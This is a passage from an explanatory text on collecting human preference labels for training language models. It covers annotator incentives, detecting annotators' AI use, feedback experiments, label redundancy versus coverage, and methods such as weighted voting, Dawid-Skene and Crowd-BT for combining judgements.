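In theory, a bonus with a fixed pass mark has a drawback when annotators know how it works. If there are many tests, a very careful annotator is almost sure of the bonus and can ease off until they are only just above the pass mark. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that, with such a bonus, the company's loss from being unable to see effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of tests. If the company instead pays in proportion to the average test score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 25 tests to 100 would cut the loss by a little over half with a bonus and by three quarters with proportional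 pay. But the proof assumes that annotators weigh pay against effort precisely, and many real annotators may not think about the pass mark.

### Annotators who use AI

An annotator can ask a chatbot which response is better and copy its answer, have it write the justification, or let an AI agent in the browser do the whole task. The checks described so far are poorly suited to catching this, because a good model would pass most hidden test items, especially easy ones, and would write a fluent reason for its choice. An annotator who uses one might even look like the best person on the team, because their labels would be consistent. But those labels would record the model's preferences, and several annotators using similar models would make the same mistakes.

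Projects have started to check annotators' behavior for signs of AI use. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a project in which people judged online posts about well-being. The researchers banned AI tools, blocked agents that run in the browser, and had the website flag anyone who selected and copied the text of an item. They excluded people flagged during the initial comprehension check and dropped annotations flagged later. They accept that no set of measures can rule out AI use completely. For example, someone could still photograph the screen with a phone. People also sometimes select text just to keep their place while reading.

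The best-known measurements of AI use among crowd workers come from writing tasks. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts. In a follow-up study that year, they estimated a rate of around 30% among workers given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this rate by about half.

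These figures probably do not carry over to preference data. Writing a summary takes much longer than choosing between two responses, so using AI for it saves more effort. On the other hand, models and browser agents have improved greatly since 2023, and many projects now ask for written reasons as well as a choice. Estimates for preference comparisons are hard to find, so developers who want one have to measure AI use themselves. They could, for example, have some annotators work under supervision and compare their choices and explanations with those of people working alone.

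### Feedback in two OpenAI projects

Feedback is meant to improve the poor work that checks identify. After a 2019 project, OpenAI researchers concluded that their annotators had been judging something different from the quality the researchers had in mind. In the 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues kept in much closer contact with the annotators.

The researchers first judged many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few annotators, then wrote the instructions. New annotators went through paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. During production, 10–20% of each annotator's work came from a shared pool. The researchers used this pool to estimate how good each annotator was, and showed annotators cases where they had disagreed with others. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room,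 attend office hours, or go through disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The researchers kept good annotators for the whole project and fired the worst.

The researchers also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standards annotators apply. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model. Because this material stayed the same, a change in how often annotators preferred the human-written summaries would probably have meant that their standards had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant.

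Agreement between researchers and annotators was much higher than in 2019, but the raw figures are not comparable because annotators chose among four texts in the first project (25% chance agreement) and between two in the second (50%). The table therefore gives kappa in brackets, assuming that people who guess pick each option equally often.

| Who agreed | 2019, positive writing, four options | 2019, summaries, four options | 2020, summaries, two options |
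| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two annotators | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two researchers | 62% (0.49) | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |

The 2019 figures come from a breakdown in an appendix to the paper, which gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between annotators. The main text gives the same two numbers as the agreement between researchers and annotators.

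For summaries, kappa between researchers and annotators rose from about 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. The 2020 figure, which corresponds to 77% agreement, comes from one subset of that year's data. The estimate for all the training data is 73%, or a kappa of 0.46, which is still far above the 2019 level. Researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, so the second task does not seem to have been much easier for people who understood what the researchers wanted.

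It is tempting to credit the feedback, but many other things changed:

- In 2019, Scale had to return labels very quickly because the model was learning as they came in. In 2020, annotators worked through large batches.
- The later project used different annotators from several suppliers, paid them by the hour and selected them for agreement with the researchers.
- Annotators in 2020 had much more detailed instructions. They also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the original post, which brought ambiguities to light.
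- The summaries came from different models, and the researchers restricted the human-written ones to a narrow range of lengths.
- The 2020 agreement figures leave out comparisons on which either person had no preference, which probably raises them.

The comparison shows that annotators can agree with researchers about as well as researchers agree with one another. It does not show how much of the improvement came from feedback. Selection alone may not have improved the reward model much, since excluding annotators with lower agreement did not make it more accurate.

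In OpenAI's 2021 work on summarizing whole books, a second person read annotators' work and gave them feedback on it. BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, reported that agreement rose by about 15% after a redesign of its annotation task. A redesign can raise agreement by asking a clearer question, without teaching annotators anything, and that may take less work than correcting the same misunderstanding one person at a time.

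### Experiments on feedback and training

A large rise in agreement during a project can be misleading. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022), eight people in Myanmar worked in four pairs to label Burmese Facebook posts as hate speech or not. For four days, the members of each pair labeled the same 100 posts separately, then discussed their disagreements on a call with a trainer. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93%.

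Most of this rise came from annotators labeling fewer posts as hate speech. They labeled an average of 36% of posts as hate speech on the first day, 6% on the second day, after one discussion, and 5% on the fourth. Nearly every answer was now "no", which raised chance agreement from about 59% to 90%, so kappa rose only from about 0.24 to 0.31.

Nkemelu and colleagues anticipated this objection and chose the agreement rate deliberately. They point out that if one annotator finds the single hateful post among 100 and the other misses it, the two agree on 99% of posts but have a kappa of zero. Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer is rare, as they say, but a high agreement rate is just as hard, since it mainly shows that both annotators usually say no.

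The discussions may still have taught the annotators something important about what counted as hate speech. The guidelines counted an attack as hate speech only if it targeted people for a characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, so calling the army corrupt did not qualify. The researchers had put the posts in random order, so the first day's posts were unlikely to be so much worse than the second day's. The annotators had probably started with a broader idea of hate speech and learned the narrower one. The study had no group that labeled the posts without discussions, so it cannot show how much the annotators would have learned from practice alone.

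Randomized experiments deal with this problem. In 2012, Steven Dow and colleagues had online workers write reviews of products they owned. Some received feedback from an expert, some assessed their own work, and some did neither. Both expert feedback and self-assessment led to better reviews and helped workers improve over time. Workers who received expert feedback also revised their reviews more. Self-assessment is interesting for developers because it costs so little.

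In 2021, Nikita Nangia and colleagues compared ways of getting crowdworkers to write difficult reading-comprehension questions. Asking for written explanations did not help on its own. It did help to train workers and then repeatedly give them feedback and select among them based on expert judgements. The same process did not help when the judgements came from other crowdworkers, which is a reason to be cautious about peer feedback. Both experiments involved writing, though, and learning to write better reviews does not necessarily make someone better at judging them.

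In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested training people in how to make comparisons. Participants watched pairs of short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid and said which path they preferred. They knew the scoring rules: each move lost a point, a coin earned a point, and reaching the goal earned 50. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of ten. One group learned to prefer the clip in which the vehicle earned more points. Another learned to prefer the clip with better decisions, judged by how many points the vehicle could still be expected to earn. The third had no such training.

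These two rules can lead to opposite choices. Suppose one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal, and another loses points by moving towards it. The first has the higher score so far, but the second has made better decisions.

After training, both groups followed their rule more closely than the untrained group did. The researchers then trained a reward model on each group's choices, using the formula that matched the rule the group had learned. Labels from people trained to judge decisions produced better reward models than labels from untrained people. But labels from people trained to count points gave comparatively poor results, even though these people had also followed their rule more closely.

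In a second experiment, people learned a rule in one game and then judged clips from another. Those trained to count points still followed their rule in the new game, but those trained to judge decisions did not follow theirs significantly more than untrained people did. The latter group also reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect that the more complicated rule had tired them out. Written guidelines for chatbot responses can be far more complicated than either rule, so annotators who apply them well in training may not do so on unfamiliar material.

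### Learning the task or learning to agree

Feedback can teach annotators the task, but it can also teach them to guess what a reviewer will say, and either way their agreement with the reviewer rises. Discussion had a strong effect on agreement among Stiennon and colleagues, who normally agreed on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Presumably some of them had noticed mistakes, though some may simply have been persuaded.

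Whether conformity is a problem depends on what the labels are for. The 2020 project used the researchers' judgement as its standard, so annotators were supposed to learn to think like the researchers. The same feedback would have defeated the purpose of Community Alignment, which was to record how people's preferences differ. Its reviewers could reasonably criticize a lazy explanation, but not a preference for a religious response over a secular one.

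To test whether feedback has taught an annotator more than one reviewer's preferences, a developer can compare the annotator's judgments on a new set of comparisons with those of two researchers, only one of whom has been giving the feedback. If agreement with both researchers rises, say from 65% to 75%, the annotator has learned something that does not depend on one reviewer's taste. If agreement rises only with the researcher who gave the feedback, the annotator has probably learned that person's preferences. The comparisons need to be new because people can remember the answers to old ones. The test will miss any bias that both researchers share.

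Feedback is unlikely to cause this when anyone can confirm the correction, as with the broken links that Anthropic's annotators overlooked. When the instructions do not settle a matter of taste, the reviewer can propose a new rule for everyone or leave the label as it is.

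## How many annotators should judge each comparison

A developer who can pay for 30,000 labels could collect one label for each of 30,000 comparisons or three for each of 10,000. Single labels cover more prompts and more kinds of response, but every mistake goes into the training data. With three labels, two annotators can outvote one who misclicks. For training data, one label per comparison usually seems better, as long as the developer has a small share labeled several times to measure agreement. Several labels per comparison are better when comparisons are expensive to prepare or when the developer needs to know how divided people are.

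### What a majority of three can do

Suppose that each annotator is right with probability p, where "right" means choosing the response that most careful readers would prefer. A majority of three is right when all three annotators are right, or when exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that one annotator's mistake on a comparison does not make the others more likely to get it wrong. Under that assumption, voting improves accuracy most, by nearly ten percentage points, when annotators are right about 79% of the time. It adds only 2.5 points at 55% accuracy and about four at 95%.

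Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for how often the majority of an odd number of annotators is correct, and note that the returns from adding annotators diminish quickly. If each annotator is correct 90% of the time, the majority of three is correct 97% of the time, and increasing the number to eleven adds less than three percentage points.

The formula also assumes that annotators are equally accurate. An extended version of that work, *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), covers the case where they differ. If three annotators are right 95%, 75% and 55% of the time, their majority is right 86% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the best annotator alone. Another option is to weight votes by reliability.

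### From 72% to 77% in the summarization project

Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that their annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. On the comparisons that enough annotators had judged, one annotator's label also matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the most common of three labels matched it 77% of the time. (This is separate from the 77% agreement between researchers and single annotators mentioned earlier, which comes from a different subset.)

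Five points may look like a poor return on three times the labels. But the gain in accuracy was probably larger, as a calculation with equal, independent errors shows:

1. As before, 72% agreement implies that each annotator is right about 83% of the time.
2. Putting 83% into the majority formula gives an accuracy of about 92%.
3. If the researcher is also right 83% of the time, the majority and the researcher are both right on 77% of comparisons and both wrong on 1%. They should therefore agree on 78%.

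The prediction is close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed. In this calculation, the error rate falls from 17% to under 8%, but agreement rises by only six points because the researcher also makes mistakes and would match even perfect labels only 83% of the time.

The calculation depends on assumptions that real comparisons do not meet. Some comparisons are much harder than others, and voting helps little when each person's choice is close to random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better.

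Shared biases are a bigger problem, since extra votes reinforce them. Suppose that on one comparison in five, most people, including the researchers, prefer the worse response because it is longer. Every agreement figure would be the same as without the bias. The table shows four situations that all produce 72% agreement between annotators:

| Situation | Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three | Majority's agreement with a researcher |
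| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All comparisons equally hard | 83% | 92% | 78% |
| Half easy (95% accuracy), half hard (63%) | 79% | 84% | 75% |
| 44% obvious, the rest coin tosses | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Equally hard, but most people are wrong on one in five | 70% | 75% | 78% |

The observed 77% makes the coin-toss case unlikely, but we can't conclude much more from it. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and their similar estimates have standard errors of two to four points, so the true figure could easily be 75% or 78%. No agreement figure could distinguish the first row from the last, because the researchers share the bias.

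### What 30,000 labels buy

Even if three labels do raise accuracy from 83% to 92%, the developer gives up two thirds of the comparisons. A rough rule for weighing the two is:

information ≈ n × (2p − 1)²

Here n is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that the final label is right. The term 2p − 1 is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, which is zero for random labels. It is squared because a signal half as strong takes four times as much data to detect.

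If annotators are 83% accurate, one label on each of 30,000 comparisons gives 30,000 × 0.44, or about 13,200 units. Three labels on each of 10,000 comparisons give 10,000 × 0.72, or about 7,200.

For the same number of labels, labeling more comparisons once each would give more information than having three annotators vote on each comparison, at any level of annotator accuracy above 50%. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, use the same squared term, (2p − 1)², to study test sets, where p is an annotator's accuracy. Their algebra shows that voting among three raises 2p − 1 by at most half, so each comparison carries at most 2.25 times as much information for three times the labels. They add that voting helps most when all comparisons are equally difficult, so the real return would be lower.

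The rule depends on the optimistic assumption that the ten-thousandth comparison is as useful as the first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a smaller starting set hardly improved the reward model, whereas adding curated data improved it steadily. That experiment did not compare single labels with repeated labels, but it suggests that adding more comparisons may not make a dataset more useful, particularly if the additional labels share the same biases.

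The number of different people matters as well as the number of labels. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) separates two sources of error when m annotators each judge n comparisons. In simplified form:

error variance ≈ W / (m × n) + B / m

The variance of an estimate based on preference labels comes from variation within each person's judgments and variation between people. Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the first part. If 20 people supply 1,500 labels each, the variance due to differences between people is 15 times larger than if 300 people supply 100 each, although the total is 30,000 labels in both cases. A developer can therefore reduce the influence of individual tastes by spreading the labels across more annotators, even if each comparison is judged only once. This requires more recruitment and training, and leaves fewer labels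 per person for checking their work.

### Experiments with fixed budgets

The closest experiment to the 30,000-label example is in *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021). With a budget of 12,000 labels, the paper compared labeling 12,000 examples once with labeling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority vote. The comparison covered four language tasks, such as detecting offensive posts, and three models of very different sizes. Single labels gave higher scores every time. The average score for detecting offensive posts was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the averages were 58.7 and 56.9.

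These gaps are small given that one training set was three times the size of the other. A developer who chose triple labels for another reason, such as measuring disagreement, would not have lost much.

According to the theory in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017), single labels are best once annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The estimate of 83% for the summarization project is only just above that, but in the paper's experiments single labels were also best at much lower accuracy. In one experiment, which used real crowdworkers' labels of objects in photographs and a budget of 35,000 labels, one label per image worked better than any larger number tested, up to seven.

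That result came from a method that estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions. An older method can tell good annotators from bad ones only when their labels overlap. In one simulation, where only a fifth of the annotators knew the answers and the rest guessed, the older method did better with five labels per image than with one.

Sheng and colleagues found more cases in which repeated labeling worked better than labeling new examples. They took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained simple models called decision trees. On a mushroom dataset, when labels were only 60% accurate and there were 100 examples to start from, buying more labels for the existing examples worked better than buying new examples. With 80% accuracy and 50 starting examples, buying new examples worked better. Repeated labeling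 tended to be the better choice when labels were very noisy and the model had already gained most of what it could from new examples.

The rule of thumb fails to predict the mushroom result at 60% accuracy because it does not allow for diminishing returns from new examples. But 60% is far below the accuracy that the summarization figures suggest, and the researchers acknowledge that artificial errors are independent, unlike real annotators' errors. All three studies also used tasks with a correct answer, so they are indirect evidence about preferences.

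### When several labels are worth the money

The 30,000-label calculation favors single labels partly because it treats the comparisons themselves as free. This is often nearly true, since a developer can take prompts from users and have models write the responses, but not if a specialist spends half an hour writing each prompt. Sheng and colleagues include the cost of preparing examples in their experiments. When preparing an example cost as much as three labels and annotators were 60% accurate, five labels per example beat one on almost all 12 datasets.

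At 83% accuracy, a comparison with three labels carries about 1.64 times as much information as one with a single label. If preparing it costs c times as much as a label, three labels are the better choice when:

1.64 / (3 + c) > 1 / (1 + c)

This holds when c is above about 2.1. If a label takes five minutes and annotators and prompt writers earn the same, three labels make sense once a prompt takes more than about 11 minutes to write. A developer may also run out of suitable prompts, for instance in a language with few users, and can then use extra labels only on comparisons that have already been labeled.

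When experts are scarce, the choice is instead between one expert and several less qualified people. If three generalists are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time, so they could replace an expert of that accuracy. But their errors often won't be independent. For example, if most laypeople would fall for a fluent but wrong medical answer, a majority vote would favor it.

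The best choice also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents, and averaged results over five tasks with two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024. A mixture worked best for part of the range in between. The dollar amounts are specific to those tasks, but it makes sense for a developer who has enough examples to start spending more on quality.

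Developers commonly collect more labels for test sets than for training data. In their 2019 project, for example, Ziegler and colleagues used the majority of three annotators in final evaluations. Extra labels help developers measure a reward model's true accuracy. A perfect reward model would score only 83% against single labels that are 83% accurate, but 92% against the majority of three such labels.

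Extra labels per item are less useful for deciding which of two models is better. Label errors lower both models' scores, and Dorner and Hardt prove that with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better model. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, margin and budget numerically and found no exception. The result may not hold when items are expensive or when label errors favor the worse model. The second condition is a concern for preference data, because annotators and a poor reward model may both rate long responses higher.

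Tests that compare a model's output with people's average rating, rather than their majority choice, can need far more annotators. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggests that as many as 100 per item could help detect differences between models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for the same people rating many items, each with their own habits, which raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. If the test only counts which model wins on each item, the 2024 paper favors adding items over adding annotators.

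Measuring disagreement also requires several labels, because one label cannot show whether people split 95 to 5 or 55 to 45. Three labels per comparison are enough to estimate average agreement over a whole dataset, but not the split on a single comparison. Even when people are evenly divided, three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time.

A reward model trained on many comparisons with one label each may not learn which ones are divisive. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models predicted score differences about as large for comparisons that had split the annotators as for those where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

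Using annotator agreement directly in training can reduce the number of comparisons needed, but each comparison needs several labels. Kaufmann and colleagues used the four labels on each MultiPref comparison to estimate how strong the preference was, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. This still takes about 2.8 times as many labels as labeling every comparison once.

### Labeling only some comparisons more than once

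Developers can collect more labels for some comparisons than for others. In the 2019 project, five annotators answered each query in a 5% subset, and one annotator answered each of the rest. For every 100 queries, this takes 120 labels instead of 100. With 10,000 queries, 500 would have five labels each, enough to estimate the agreement rate with a standard error of no more than about two percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues' shared pool served a similar purpose, and they needed it to compare single labels with a majority of three.

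A small shared sample measures quality but corrects few errors. To correct more of them without always collecting three labels, a developer can collect two and ask a third annotator only if those two differ. This always gives the same answer as a majority of three, because a third vote cannot overturn two matching ones. If two annotators agree 72% of the time, this method takes an average of 2.28 labels per comparison. A budget of 30,000 labels then covers about 13,160 comparisons and yields about 9,500 units of information, compared with 7,200 from always collecting three labels and 13,200 from collecting one.

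The saving does make redundancy worthwhile at lower preparation costs. The table uses the same rule of thumb to show how much preparing a comparison must cost, measured in labels, before each plan beats single labels:

| Accuracy of one annotator | Always three labels | Two labels, and a third if they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 83% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.0 |

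Another option is to label everything once, train a model, and spend the rest of the budget relabeling examples whose labels look wrong. Chen and colleagues labeled 10,000 examples once, picked the 1,000 labels that disagreed most with the trained model's predictions, and collected two more for each. With the same total of 12,000 labels as their other plans, this scored only slightly higher on average than single labeling, rising from 81.5 to 81.6 on offensive posts and from 58.7 to 59.1 on sentence pairs. On preference data, a reward model's bias toward long responses could direct the extra labels to the wrong comparisons.

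Sheng and colleagues found that sending extra labels to the examples with the most divided votes worked worse in the long run than spreading labels evenly. The procedure kept returning to a small set of divided examples and never went back to those on which the first few annotators had agreed on the wrong answer. Choosing examples by both the votes and the model's uncertainty worked better than either method, with an average accuracy of 79.5% against 73.7% for even spreading, though again with labels only 60% accurate. Preference data could make the procedure even more likely to get stuck on divided examples, because some pairs of responses are equally good and no number of votes will settle them.

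A limit on the number of labels avoids this. For *HelpSteer2*, three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41 annotators per response, which implies that about one response in five needed the extra two. Giving every response five annotators would have required nearly 50% more labels. The first HelpSteer dataset used only one annotator per response, but NVIDIA's researchers concluded from early trials that closer agreement between annotators was crucial for training.

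The rule adds annotators only when ratings are far apart. It would add none for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, even though these range from poor to good, or when all three annotators overrated a long answer. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the roughly 10% of samples that still had a gap of more than two points. Together with the vendor's own filtering, this removed about half of all annotations, so each usable rating required much more annotation than the average of 3.41 suggests.

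## Combining several judgements into one label

If two of three annotators prefer response A, a developer can record A as the winner, record that A got two thirds of the votes, or give more weight to the annotator who has been most accurate in the past. The first option, majority voting, is common. Among text datasets with several labels to combine, Klie and colleagues found that 34% used a majority vote, 1% used a statistical model of the annotators, and 46% did not clearly explain their method. *Diverging Preferences* describes majority voting as standard for preference data.

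### Counting votes and averaging scores

A majority vote needs no information about the annotators. Klie and colleagues call it a strong baseline, and one project in their survey got better results from it than from a statistical model. But a careless annotator's vote counts as much as a careful one's, and a 2–1 split produces the same label as a 3–0 split.

If annotators also say how much better one response is, a developer can average their scores. Suppose the scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Scores of −1, −1 and 3 give a majority for the first response but an average of 0.33, which slightly favours the second. The average is the better result if the third annotator noticed a serious error that the others missed, but the majority is better if that annotator simply tends to give extreme scores.

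Groups of annotators can use a scale differently. In HelpSteer3, most subsets had many scores near −2 and 2, but scores in the multilingual subset clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors involved may have trained their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

### Weighting votes by reliability

Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and they vote A, B and B. A majority vote gives B. But if A is the better response, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and if B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

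A weighted vote gives the same answer if each annotator's weight is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the annotator's accuracy. The 90% annotator gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, so A wins by 2.20 to 0.81. Using the accuracies themselves as weights would wrongly make B win by 1.2 to 0.9. An annotator who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts towards B.

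With these three people, the weighted vote always follows the best annotator, so it is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote. The other two votes only change how confident the developer can be in the label, which is 95% likely to be right when all three agree and 80% likely when both of the others disagree with the best annotator.

Developers can estimate each annotator's accuracy from hidden test items, which doesn't require annotators to judge the same comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting annotators by how consistent they are with themselves. This doesn't require overlap either, but it gives full weight to annotators who are consistently biased. A third option is to weight annotators by how often they have agreed with the weighted consensus, and *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system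 that does this for sorting products. The weight of anyone who agrees more often than not drifts towards the maximum, and if this happens for most annotators, the rule turns back into a majority vote.

### Dawid-Skene estimation

The best-known method for estimating reliability without known answers comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. The method estimates the answers and the error rates together, improving each in turn.

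For preference data, the two possible answers are "first response better" and "second response better". The algorithm has four steps, with the formulas as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives them, adapted here to allow for annotators who judge only some of the comparisons:

1. Make a first guess at each answer. The share of votes for each response will do, so votes of A, B and B start A at 33%.
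2. Estimate how each annotator labels comparisons of each type. For annotator m, the chance of giving label j when the true answer is k is the sum of P(k) over the comparisons that m labeled j, divided by the sum of P(k) over all the comparisons that m judged. Also estimate how common each answer is, by averaging P(k) over the whole dataset.
3. Update the answers. For each comparison, multiply how common answer k is by the chance that each annotator would give the label they gave if k were true. Do this for both answers and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
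4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 gives each annotator two error rates, so the method can detect a habit such as favoring the first response. Suppose an annotator picks the first response 95% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Their vote for the first response multiplies the odds that it is better by only 2.4 (0.95 / 0.40), while their vote for the second multiplies the odds that the second is better by 12 (0.60 / 0.05).

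### How much overlap the estimates need

The method can work without known answers for the same reason that screening candidates on mutual agreement can: accurate people agree with each other more often. If a₁₂ is the agreement rate between annotators 1 and 2, and their errors are independent, the earlier formula for agreement can be rewritten as:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Two annotators provide one equation with two unknown accuracies. Three annotators provide three equations, which a developer can solve:

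(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1) × (2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

In the earlier example, the best annotator would agree with each of the others on 58% of comparisons, and the other two would agree with each other on 52%. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the best annotator's accuracy is 90%. An accuracy of 10% would fit equally well, because swapping every annotator's accuracy and error rate leaves the agreement rates unchanged. To rule this out, the developer has to assume that most annotators do better than chance.

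According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the general condition is that at least three annotators have to label enough of the same data. This can require many shared comparisons. If the two weaker annotators share only 100, their measured agreement will fall below 50% about three times in ten, and the formula will then have no sensible solution.

Each annotator's accuracy is harder to estimate when the team is large. If 1,000 people produce three labels for each of 10,000 comparisons, each person judges 30, and any two people share an average of 0.06 comparisons. The algorithm can still compare each person with everyone who judged the same items, but even with a perfect answer key, an accuracy of 75% estimated from 30 comparisons would have a standard error of eight percentage points. If 20 people did the same work, each pair would share about 158 comparisons. *HelpSteer2*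 used about 1,000 annotators and reports that individuals rarely judged the same samples. A calibration set judged by everyone would provide overlap.

### When most annotators share a bias

Dawid-Skene estimation assumes that once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's error does not make another's more likely. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification of reality that has nonetheless proved very useful. The assumption is risky for preference data, where annotators may favor the same kinds of response.

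Suppose two annotators always choose the longer response, which is better in 60% of comparisons, while a careful third annotator is right 90% of the time. The first two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the careful annotator on 58% of comparisons. The formula then gives the first two an accuracy of 100% and the careful annotator 58%. The final labels always favor the longer response and are right 60% of the time. A majority vote would produce the same labels, but it wouldn't misleadingly suggest that two of the annotators are perfect.

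Hidden test items would help here if they resembled the normal work and their answers didn't share the same bias. The first two annotators would score about 60% and the careful one about 90%, and a vote with weights based on those scores would follow the careful annotator.

Dawid-Skene can also produce wrong labels when workers' skills vary by type of item. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares it with majority voting in two situations. When most workers are guessing, majority voting does badly and Dawid-Skene identifies the few experts. When there are two types of item and some workers are experts in only one, Dawid-Skene can give those workers most of the weight and mislabel the other type. A dataset that mixes code with poetry carries the same risk. A developer could estimate reliability separately for each category, but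 each estimate would use fewer labels.

The model has a clear advantage when its assumptions hold. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) proves that majority voting can need more labels than better methods to reach the same accuracy.

### Adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid-Skene estimation treats every comparison as a separate question. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score, so a response's results in one comparison help to predict its results in others. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined the two ideas in a method called Crowd-BT. It gives each annotator k a reliability η, between 0 and 1:

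P(k prefers A to B) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

P(A beats B) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, which is 73% when A's score is one point higher. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 then chooses A 68% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.6 chooses it 55% of the time. An annotator with a reliability of 0.5 chooses at random whatever the scores are, so their labels don't affect the estimated scores. Below 0.5, the method treats the labels as reversed. The method finds the scores and reliabilities that make the observed choices most probable.

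Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with 100 objects to rank and ten annotators judging each of 400 pairs. They ran Crowd-BT twice, once starting from the assumption that everyone was perfect and once starting from each annotator's results on five pairs with known answers. The table gives the share of all pairs of objects that each method put in the right order:

| Average reliability of annotators | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming everyone is perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers |
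| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |

When most of the simulated annotators were wrong, Crowd-BT did worse than the plain model because it gave more weight to the wrong annotators. Adding a handful of known answers fixed this. Real biases may be harder to correct. The simulated annotators made errors on all kinds of pairs, whereas an annotator who favors longer responses is wrong only when the longer response is worse. Five test items might not include such a case, and a single reliability score can't show that an annotator is right on one kind of comparison and wrong on another.

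The gains on real data were smaller. In the same paper, 624 people made 12,728 judgments of which of two texts was harder to read. At each method's best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order and plain Bradley-Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley-Terry discarded information that the model could have used, and gave 67.0%, the worst of the four methods tested.

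Crowd-BT can work even if no two people judge the same pair, as long as each object appears in many comparisons. When Chen and colleagues spread 4,000 simulated labels over about 4,000 pairs, with one label each, the method ordered 95.5% of pairs correctly. With ten labels on each of 400 pairs, it ordered 89.3% correctly. Each object appeared in about 80 comparisons in both cases, but a chatbot's response usually appears in only one or a few. For preference data, the scores would therefore have to come from a reward model, which can learn from similar responses but can also learn the annotators' shared biases.

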